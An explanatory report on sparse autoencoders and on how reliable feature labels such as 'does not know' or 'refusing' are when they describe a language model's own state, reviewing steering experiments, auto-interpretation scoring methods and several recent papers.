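# How reliable are labels that say a sparse autoencoder feature is about the model itself?

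## What a label about the model itself claims

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it does a long series of calculations whose intermediate results are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are called features, and a person or another language model gives each one a label, which is a short description in ordinary words.

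Many labels describe the text that the model is reading. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, as well as features for brain science and transit infrastructure. Other labels, such as "refusing", "knows this entity" and "aware of being tested", describe the model itself. These labels are self-referential because they ascribe a state, an act or an identity to the model that is running.

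A self-referential label is harder to check than a label about the text. When the bridge feature fires, a reader can see whether the passage mentions the bridge, but no reader can tell from a passage whether the model processing it lacks an answer. The texts that models learn from also contain many people who refuse requests, don't know things or suspect a test, so a feature for one of these topics and a feature for the model's own state could fire on much the same sentences.

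### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both read the vector and add their output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Layers use the stream to pass information to later layers, but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier next tokens.

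An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one token and one depth. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers can usually learn little from a single entry because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers look for directions, which are fixed proportions among all the entries. The working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that a model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by using nearly perpendicular directions.

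### How an SAE rewrites the vector

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number per feature, the feature's activation:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from those activations, using one learned direction $d_i$ per feature and a constant vector $b$:

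$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature's activation, so that the SAE uses few features at a time. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

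As a small example, suppose that the activation vector has two entries and the dictionary has three features, labelled "basketball", "unfamiliar name" and "apology". Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as weights, every $b_i$ is −0.5, $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1. A question about an obscure basketball player produces the vector (3, 2). The encoder gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "basketball" and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for "unfamiliar name". For "apology" it gives −1.8 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then reconstructs the vector as (2.5, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and the loss is 4.5.

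Activations of 3 and 2 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly, with a loss of 5. The SAE gets a lower loss by rebuilding it slightly inaccurately. Some designs avoid this shrinkage. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it. Their training penalized the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Another variant, mentioned in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), keeps only the *k* largest activations.

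Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to about a third of the variance may therefore be missing from the dictionary, and feature labels don't describe that part.

Training a sparse autoencoder favors directions that can reconstruct the model's activation vectors with few features active at once. The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, including whether it represents the model's own state or somebody else's. The label comes afterwards, usually from the feature's top-activating contexts, which are the passages in a large corpus on which it fires most strongly.

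### Steering

Because layers communicate by addition, a researcher can join in. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

With $\alpha$ above zero, later layers receive a vector like the one they would get if the feature had fired more strongly. With $\alpha$ below zero, the researcher takes some of the feature away. Here is the toy vector before and after steering with "unfamiliar name":

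| Intervention | Vector | "Basketball" | "Unfamiliar name" | "Apology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Add 2 × "unfamiliar name" | (3, 4) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 2 × "unfamiliar name" | (3, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "unfamiliar name" also activated "apology", which was inactive before, because the two directions overlap. If the model now apologises, it is unclear which feature caused it. In a dictionary of millions of features, the overlaps are smaller, but there are far more of them.

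The pushes can also be large. Ferrando and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550 for one model, roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector at the layers concerned. A push that large might change behaviour whatever its direction, so they repeated the intervention with ten random features at the same strength. This matched random control separates the effect of the chosen feature from the effect of any push of that size.

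A feature that fires on a concept also may not produce that concept when used for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well its activations match the tokens it promotes, and an output score, for how well those tokens match its effect on generated text. Features with a high output score steered well, while those with a high input score were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. A label drawn from top-activating contexts is therefore a claim about what activates the feature, and the feature's effect on output needs a separate test.

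### Base models and chat models

The word "model" in a self-referential label is also ambiguous, because it can mean a base model or a chat model. A base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to produce a chat model, which answers questions and sometimes declines to.

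Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this later training mostly refines one of the many characters the network can already simulate. On their account, the Assistant is something like a character in a story, and the network is more like the story's author. They are unsure how complete this account is, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the rest, because an author can know things that a character doesn't.

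It also bears on where features come from. The SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used for most of their work learned from a base model's activations on pre-training text, yet steering with the resulting features changed when the chat model declined to answer. Marks and colleagues report that SAEs typically transfer well in this way. So a direction that now affects what the assistant admits to not knowing may have started out as a direction for ignorance in general, anybody's. Post-training might have given it a new job, or might only have made the assistant one more person to whom the old concept applies. (They also warn that representations reused from pre-training may simply be the easier ones to interpret, in which case researchers would find more of them than their real share.)

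### Four readings of one label

At least four different features could carry the label "does not know the answer". Here, knowing an answer means only that the model can produce it when someone asks plainly.

- On the **text reading**, the feature responds to text about something unknown, whoever is in the dark.
- On the **character reading**, it tracks ignorance that belongs to the assistant as a speaker in the dialogue.
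- On the **component reading**, it is a working part of the process that produces "I don't know", without representing that process.
- On the **self-representation reading**, it carries the information that the network itself has no answer, and later computation uses it as that information. (Philosophers disagree about what "as" requires.)

They predict different things:

| Reading | When the feature fires | What steering does |
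|---|---|---|
| Text | On any passage about something unknown, including news reports and novels | Adding it brings in talk of the unknown, whoever is speaking |
| Character | When the assistant is ignorant in its role, even if the network could answer | Adding it makes the assistant profess ignorance; subtracting it can release an answer that the network has |
| Component | On whatever switches that part on: a hard problem, an odd name, a vague question | It shifts the odds of "I don't know", perhaps only together with other parts |
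| Self-representation | When the network has no answer, whatever the wording or the role | It shifts everything that depends on having an answer, such as declining, hedging or looking it up, and leaves statements about other people's ignorance alone |

Ferrando and colleagues describe an "unknown" feature in Gemma 2B IT, a small chat model from Google, that shows how hard it is to choose between reading a feature as about the text and reading it as about the model. Its top-activating contexts include a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a card game whose platforms are yet to be announced and a patient whose condition the police had not disclosed. Nobody in these passages is asking the model anything. Going by the passages alone, the reading about the text is clearly better.

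But the feature was found by a different method, a search for features whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The search used only questions that the model answered, leaving out the ones it declined. The feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%, meaning that it puts a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer in the correct order about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Since the model had not declined any of these questions, the feature was not merely reflecting an admission of ignorance. That is some evidence for self-representation, but it is weak, because obscure subjects would give the same result. The model makes more mistakes about them, and text about them may well be vaguer. Telling the two explanations apart would require holding the question fixed and changing what the model knows.

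The clearest illustration of the character reading is in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is told that it is a preschool student and asked about the square root of 27, it says it doesn't know and suggests blocks instead. Without that instruction, it correctly answers 3√3. The preschool role boosts features for "I don't know" even though the network has the answer. A feature that represented the network's own lack of an answer should be inactive here.

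The same small circuit contains a good candidate for the component reading, a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved". The feature is active for the square root of 27 even when the prompt describes a graduate student, and the model still answers. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answers, but steering it upwards on that question makes the preschooler more likely to decline. So the feature contributes to "I don't know", but it appears to represent the difficulty of the problem.

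Besides role-play, the options in a prompt can also lead a model to claim ignorance it doesn't have. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. Accuracy averaged about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the abstention is a bias rather than an inability. That seems too strong for the whole set, because if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, 66% implies that it knew about a third of them. Still, a feature that perfectly tracked the choice of "Unknown" would be wrong about the model's knowledge in that third.

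A model may also say "I don't know" because the question is ambiguous or incomplete. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that existing methods for deciding when a model should abstain do not separate this case from a gap in the model's knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as different grounds for abstaining and includes human values as another, as when a model refuses a harmful request. A feature for ambiguous questions would fire before many "I don't know" answers and might well help cause them, but it would be about the question rather than the model.

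### Causing a state without being about it

A feature can help cause an output without representing it, just as alcohol in the blood helps cause slurred speech without representing slurring. This difference is easy to overlook in a language model because features come with labels, and a successful steering experiment seems to confirm the label. If adding a feature makes the model say "I don't know", the feature can influence that output, but this is consistent with all four readings.

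In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study such causes in detail, using attention heads and MLPs instead of SAE features. For each prompt, they measure a margin, which is the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer minus the score of the strongest token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. To find the components that affect this margin, they fitted an adjustable gate to every component in ten chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which often fail to reverse the lean towards answering.

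The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but on average 27% of the unanswerable ones still got a margin on the side of answering. Information about a state can therefore be present in a model and still be outweighed. The three test sets contain questions with no definitive answer, passages that lack the needed fact, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. These are defects in the prompt and are the same for every model, so the component reading explains the results without self-representation.

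In their amplification experiments, multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions. But multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as a thousand left wrongful answers largely unchanged, although the gating had picked out those components as part of the decision. So a component may play a role even when steering it fails, and steering it successfully would not prove that it represents the state in its label.

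## How labels are written and tested, and where they fail

Labels for SAE features come from other language models, from researchers and, more recently, from the model that contains the feature. Other language models write almost all the labels for large dictionaries, because nobody can read through a hundred thousand features by hand. A label's wording doesn't show how much evidence its writer had.

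### Labels from another language model

The method goes back to Bills and colleagues (2023), who wanted descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of the pattern. GPT-4 was then given only the description and a passage, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and true activations, a method called simulation scoring.

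Paulo and colleagues built a cheaper, open pipeline for labeling SAE features. They ran ten million tokens of text resembling training data through a model in chunks of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and listed how strongly it fired on each. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, then wrote a label from these passages. For one feature, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label described words for movement or change, often involving a return. A million labels cost about $200.

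A label depends on which passages it is written from. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations are concise and specific but miss the feature's weaker uses, while labels written from an even sample across all strengths can be too broad to mean much. If a feature fires most strongly when a character in a novel admits ignorance, and more weakly when the model itself has no answer, a label based on the top passages would cover only the characters.

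Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long contexts, since the labelling model sees only 32 tokens at a time. Evidence that a conversation is a test, for example, could easily be spread over several pages of prompt. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the sample of ten million tokens. These could include features that fire only in conversations with an assistant.

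### Labels from researchers

Researchers usually name features that they set out to find. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, searched for features whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. In such a search, researchers have a name in mind before they find a feature, so the name may reflect what they were looking for more than what the feature represents.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a near miss of this kind in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Across 300 such prompts, the paper compared each feature's average activation on the prompts the model got wrong with its average on those it got right. For one feature, the averages differed by 2.93 standard deviations, a very large gap that would have made "about to make a mistake" a natural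 label.

The follow-up checks did not support it. Removing the feature restored none of the lost accuracy. The failures depended on the word used for the object being transferred, which shifted accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. The feature correlated with that wording. An ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations distinguished failures from successes as well as the top 100 features together. When the audit was repeated with five random seeds, the effect of the wording persisted, but the top feature changed from seed to seed. So a label about the model's own failure could have predicted the failures in this set of prompts almost perfectly and still been wrong about what the feature was.

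One method described later in this section takes human labels from tags that forum users gave their own posts, rather than from a hunch. It does rather well.

### Labels from the model itself

A feature is a direction in the model's activation space, so a researcher can label it without a corpus by inserting that direction back into the model. The usual method is to write a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, replace the placeholder's vector with the feature's direction, and use the model's answer as the label.

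Without training, this works poorly. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, note that small changes in the size of the inserted vector can produce fluent descriptions with no basis in the feature. They therefore trained an adapter, a small function that adjusts the vector before it goes in, and left the language model unchanged. Their simplest useful adapter multiplies every vector by the same number and adds the same learned vector to each:

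$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The adapter has 4,097 learned numbers for a model with 4,096 entries per activation vector. It was trained on feature directions paired with existing labels. Pepper and colleagues then tested the new labels by having a model write text to match each one and checking whether the feature fired on it. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the adapter's labels succeeded 70% of the time, against 50% for the labels it had learned from. In a smaller model, where the test was to recognise passages on which a feature fires, the best adapter only tied with the original labels (0.722 each).

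On held-out validation data, about 85% of the improvement in loss came from the constant $b$, which Pepper and colleagues describe as a prior for interpretation. Because $b$ is the same for every feature, it can't carry information about any particular one. Much of what the adapter learns is apparently how to get the model to produce label-like answers, and the content of those answers still has to come from $h$.

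Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the other route and trained the describing model itself. They gave several models the same task, which was to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 features held back from training, another language model graded how well each description matched the existing label:

| Describing model | Agreement with existing labels (out of 100) |
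|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model with the features) | 76.2 |
| Its chat version | 77.1 |
| Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activation space | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that alignment | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues call the first model's advantage privileged access. But closely related models do just as well, and a larger model does nearly as well once one activation space is mapped onto the other. The advantage comes from having activations arranged in a similar way. This helps with labelling, but it isn't what people usually mean by introspection.

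There is a more basic reason for caution. When a model describes an inserted direction as "refusing", it gives a meaning for that vector. It does not report that it is refusing anything, and at that moment it isn't. The training labels also came from automated interpretation, so if the original pipeline confused text about ignorance with the model's own ignorance, the trained model learns to repeat the confusion. (Natural language autoencoders, which turn whole activation vectors into text, are a different tool.)

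### What the scores measure

Most tests of a label measure how well it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and a set of passages, only some of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. Each passage has certain tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

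Fuzzing and detection can give usefully different scores. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers. The label "the word 'bank'" will do well at fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, but worse at detection, because it also matches passages about money. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

Neither score involves changing anything in the model. Intervention scoring does. The researchers generate text from the same prompts with and without steering, and ask how much likelier the label seems to a scorer that has read the steered text:

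$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If the scorer gives the label a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal text, the score for that pair is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Comparisons have to use equally strong steering, because strong enough steering makes the model repeat a few words over and over, and such text is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the steering changes the model's next-token probabilities.

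This kind of test finds features that the other tests miss. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description of the input predicts when it fires, and its detection score was only 0.6. For a self-referential label, though, this test's score is as ambiguous as any steering result, because more statements of ignorance in the text would raise it on all four readings.

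A feature's effect can also be read from the weights, without generating any text. The model turns its final vector into token scores by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, so a researcher can multiply the feature's direction by that matrix and list the tokens it promotes. In Liu and Deng (2026), *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, one list for Gemma-2-9B includes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". The paper counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens formed a tight, coherent group. On average, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models passed. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers and over 50% passed in the last one. These shares depend on where Liu and Deng set their cutoffs, but they also tested the lists' predictions by switching features off. In 88 to 100% of pairs, the score of a passing feature's top token changed more than it did for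 a matched feature without a coherent list.

Many features therefore have no clear list of output words. Some may affect which earlier tokens later layers attend to, and neither a list of output words nor the passages that activate the feature would reveal that. A feature that carried information about the model's own state to later layers might well work this way.

### Two labels with the same score

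To illustrate what can and can't be determined from a detection score, suppose a feature fires on ten of twenty passages. One proposed label is "text about undisclosed facts" and the other is "the model does not know".

| Passages | What the feature does | Prediction of "text about undisclosed facts" | Prediction of "the model does not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 news items about facts that nobody has released | Fires | Fires | Fires |
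| A 1969 article saying that NASA has not announced who will step onto the Moon first | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A report on a village chess final, up to the winner's name | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| 8 recipes and familiar fairy tales | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A famous detective story, up to the unmasking | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| A small firm's staff list, up to an extension number | Silent | Silent | Fires |

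Each label is correct for 9 of the 10 passages where the feature fires and 9 of the 10 where it doesn't, so both score 0.90. The labels differ on four passages, and each is correct for two of them. Their scores are no reason to prefer either label, although one is about the world and the other is about the network.

Testing more passages of the same kind wouldn't help much. The labels make different predictions only where the text leaves out a fact that the model has, or where the text leaves nothing out and the model still lacks the information. Such passages are rare in a random sample. If one passage in a thousand distinguishes the labels, a test with 100 random passages will contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

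The example also favors the label "the model does not know", because it assumes that the scorer can tell what the model knows. A real scorer is given only a label and a passage, so it would have to guess whether some other network could name the winner of a village chess final. It would be easier to look for passages about ignorance, but a scorer that does this is testing the first label instead of the second. A high score for a self-referential label may therefore reflect how well its text reading fits.

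Corpus text is the wrong material for labelling features about the model itself, because the model reads this text but didn't write it. The text usually contains no assistant who could decline a question, and any ignorance it mentions is someone else's. The model does have states of its own while it reads (it may, for example, have no good guess about the next word), but the pipeline doesn't record them. The labelling model receives only text and activation strengths, so whatever the feature tracks, the label must either describe something visible in the text or be a guess.

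To separate the two labels, someone would first have to find out which facts the model can produce, then write passages on the same topic, some about facts it can produce and some about facts it can't. None of the standard scores includes these steps.

### One label, many features

In the chess example, one feature had two equally good labels. It is also common for several features to share one label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M (a very small open research model) that human experts had annotated for an earlier project. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

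McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the label supplies 6.65. That leaves 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows the label is still choosing among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features.

The annotated features cluster around grammar, with labels like "promotes singular verbs", so collisions are more likely among them than in a random sample of a dictionary. The paper's counts per model, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, also don't add up to 722. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, which is plausible because labelling models also write short noun phrases, but this has not been measured in the paper.

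Detection scores can't reveal when a label fails to distinguish one feature from another. If two features fire on the same passages and have the same label, they get the same score, however high. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours, using texts on which one fires and the other doesn't. A label that fits both equally well would then score about 0.5, which is chance. The phrase "the refusal feature" is nearly always too strong, because a dictionary may contain a dozen features with that label, some for reading about refusals and some for producing them. An experiment on one of them gives little evidence about the rest.

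### Where a label stops applying

A label may be right about the passages it was based on and fail on others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting text from one alphabet to the other is mechanical and changes neither the wording nor the meaning.

The test used 300 sentences and Google's Gemma-3-27B. Karne first selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. Such a feature seems to follow meaning, since the two sentences share nothing else. Then he checked whether it also fired on the same sentence in other forms. Each failure to fire counted as a miss:

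| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes", for instance, did not fire on a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in Cyrillic. The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat inflated because the selection used English and Russian. That doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian columns, which grows with depth. Karne points out that Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of these forms in training data. He also allows that a more general feature may fire instead, in which case the model still represents the content.

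A feature labelled "aware of being tested" might work as an alarm in English but fail in Serbian, which should worry anyone who relies on it. Using translation to test for self-reference requires an extra check, however, because a model may have answers to fewer questions in Serbian than in English. A feature that represents the model's lack of an answer should then fire more often in Serbian, and a test that requires identical activations would wrongly count this as a failure of the label.

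### Features that depend on the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers give partly different sets of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 would mean the same direction). On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

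Stable and unstable features have different labels. The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% of the unstable labels and 32.0% of the stable ones. Given only the label, GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. Stable features also had better detection scores, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Removing them hurt the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable features.

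That is fairly good news for self-referential labels, which describe something broader than a string of letters and so resemble the labels of stable features. But it is a correlation across a whole dictionary, in a small model from 2019, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together span much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differ. An SAE may therefore have found something real and divided it up arbitrarily. If a feature labelled "self" has no counterpart in a second dictionary, the information may still be there, but we shouldn't attach the label to that single direction.

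### High scores without a trained model

An untrained transformer has random weights, so it can't know, refuse or suspect anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised the weights in several ways. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label a sample of 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

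In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. Only a control that gave every token a fresh random vector each time scored near chance. In the smaller models, the trained network scored higher than the randomised ones. Randomised networks seem to score well because they still carry information about the input word, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature fires on. This variety increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones.

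This result shows that a feature can get a good fuzzing score with no learned computation behind it, so a good score can't count as evidence that the model has the state in the label. The result isn't direct evidence against self-referential labels, because nobody reported a feature labelled "refusing" in a random network.

### How many labels are bad?

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known recent attempt to sort good labels from bad ones in a whole dictionary, but the striking figure it reports is weak. Three interpretability researchers used its visual tool for diagnosing labels, and each worked through a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B in about two hours. For each feature, the tool showed 20 passages, three labels from different language models, and each label's scores.

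By the end, the three had classed between 45% and 51% of the features as well explained. They attributed most of the other failures to the SAE, because the passages that activated the feature had no coherent pattern for a label to capture. They attributed far fewer to labels that missed a pattern.

Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier trained on those judgements decided the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both kinds of verdict with a reference set that one author had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the manual verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The finding that about half of all labels are good therefore rests mostly on the classifier's verdicts, which agreed poorly with the reference set. The experts' agreement that incoherent features are the main problem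 is more credible, but both findings come from one dictionary at one layer.

A rule based on score cutoffs alone was worse at rejecting incoherent features. It classified 58% of the features marked incoherent in the reference set as well explained.

The experts judged coherence by reading passages. A feature that followed the model's own state, such as its lack of an answer, could fire on a staff list, a chess report and a line of code. A reader would see nothing in common among these and would label the feature "incoherent", the same category as noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best described by their output may need a category of their own. If self-representing features exist, this kind of diagnosis might discard them while keeping features that merely respond to people talking about themselves.

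Li and colleagues audited apparent failures of their trained model, cases where its description didn't match the existing label, and traced 43.5% of them to a poor original label. That figure is a share of the failures, not of all labels. If a quarter of all descriptions had counted as failures, for example, poor labels would make up about 11% of the total, plus any that the model had reproduced.

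### Labels that predict what a feature does

Labels can do well with better selection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took their labels from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured how often it fired in each post and looked for the tag it matched best. A feature matched a tag well if it fired on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped rare tags, kept only features likely to affect the output, and took the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

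Then they steered the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with these features while it answered unrelated instructions. A language model judged whether the tagged topic appeared in each answer. The topic appeared nearly as often with steering as when a prompt told Gemma to include it. The gap between steering and prompting was much larger with the public labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. On the overall rating, which also covers fluency and following the instruction, steering matched a fine-tuning baseline for several forums but scored below prompting.

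When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter for effects on the output, the results barely got worse. Features picked only for matching a tag in text that the model reads also tended to cause that topic in text that the model writes. This is in slight tension with *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which found that features with high input scores steered poorly. Both results can be right because the papers measure the input side differently. Jørgensen and Hansen use a feature's match with a topic over whole posts, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses the tokens the feature promotes.

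Part of the gain came from choosing good features, since the selected ones steered better than random features even under their old Neuronpedia labels. The result therefore covers 50 hand-tuned matches, each with a separately chosen steering strength, from a dictionary of 131,000 features. It is reasonable evidence against the view that labels are generally fiction.

Testing labels against tagged forum posts doesn't work for self-referential labels without more work. Forum users can recognise a topic like baseball, but no forum tags its posts with "the model reading this has no answer". To use the method, researchers would need data tagged with the model's own states, which they could get, for example, by first asking the model each question and recording whether it can answer.

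### Dictionaries from a base model

Many of the features in this report have labels based on one model and effects measured in another. Researchers often train and label the dictionary using a base model's activations on ordinary text, then run their experiments on the chat model made from it. Pepper and colleagues worked with such a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B and, citing earlier work, agree with Marks and colleagues that the transfer is good. They mostly mean that the base model's feature directions still reconstruct the chat model's activations well, which doesn't establish that the labels are still accurate.

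Extending the earlier toy example shows what can go wrong. The activation vector now has a third entry that the base model never used, so the question about the obscure basketball player produces (3, 2, 0). "Unfamiliar name" has the direction (0, 1, 0) and still has an activation of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose chat training then creates a new direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is active whenever the assistant is about to decline. On this question it has a strength of 2, so it adds (0, 1.2, 1.6) and the vector becomes (3, 3.2, 1.6).

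The old dictionary has no feature for the new direction. "Unfamiliar name" rises to 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, although the name is no less familiar than before. The third entry, 1.6, isn't captured by any feature and becomes part of the reconstruction error. Part of the "unfamiliar name" activation now comes from the decision to decline, but a researcher who sees the feature firing strongly just before the assistant declines might conclude that it declines because the name is unfamiliar.

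Chat models also receive text that base models rarely do, such as the special markers that open the assistant's turn. Researchers often measure features at those markers because the model is about to answer there. But the labels are based on passages from books and web pages, which have no assistant turn. A label may therefore be accurate for the word "unknown" in a news report but uninformative about what the feature does at the start of an answer.

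There is a little evidence on how much this matters. In experiments by Pepper and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, text written to match an existing label activated the feature 36.6% of the time for the dictionary trained on the base model and 50.8% of the time for one trained on the chat version. The dictionaries also differ in size, layers and label writers, so the gap can't all be attributed to the change of model.

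A dictionary trained on the base model has one advantage for studying self-reference. Its features come from the model before chat training created the assistant, so the natural starting point is to interpret them as representing text or characters. But the dictionary has no dedicated features for anything chat training added, so failing to find a self-representing feature in it is very weak evidence that the chat model has none.

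## "Known entity" and "unknown entity" features

The best-known claim that SAE features show self-knowledge is based on SAEs trained on base models. While studying hallucination, Ferrando and colleagues searched Google's Gemma 2 models and found one feature that fires on the names of people and things the model can describe, and another that fires on the names of those it can't. Adding the "known entity" feature could make the chat model invent an answer, and adding the "unknown entity" feature could make it decline to answer a question about a basketball star.

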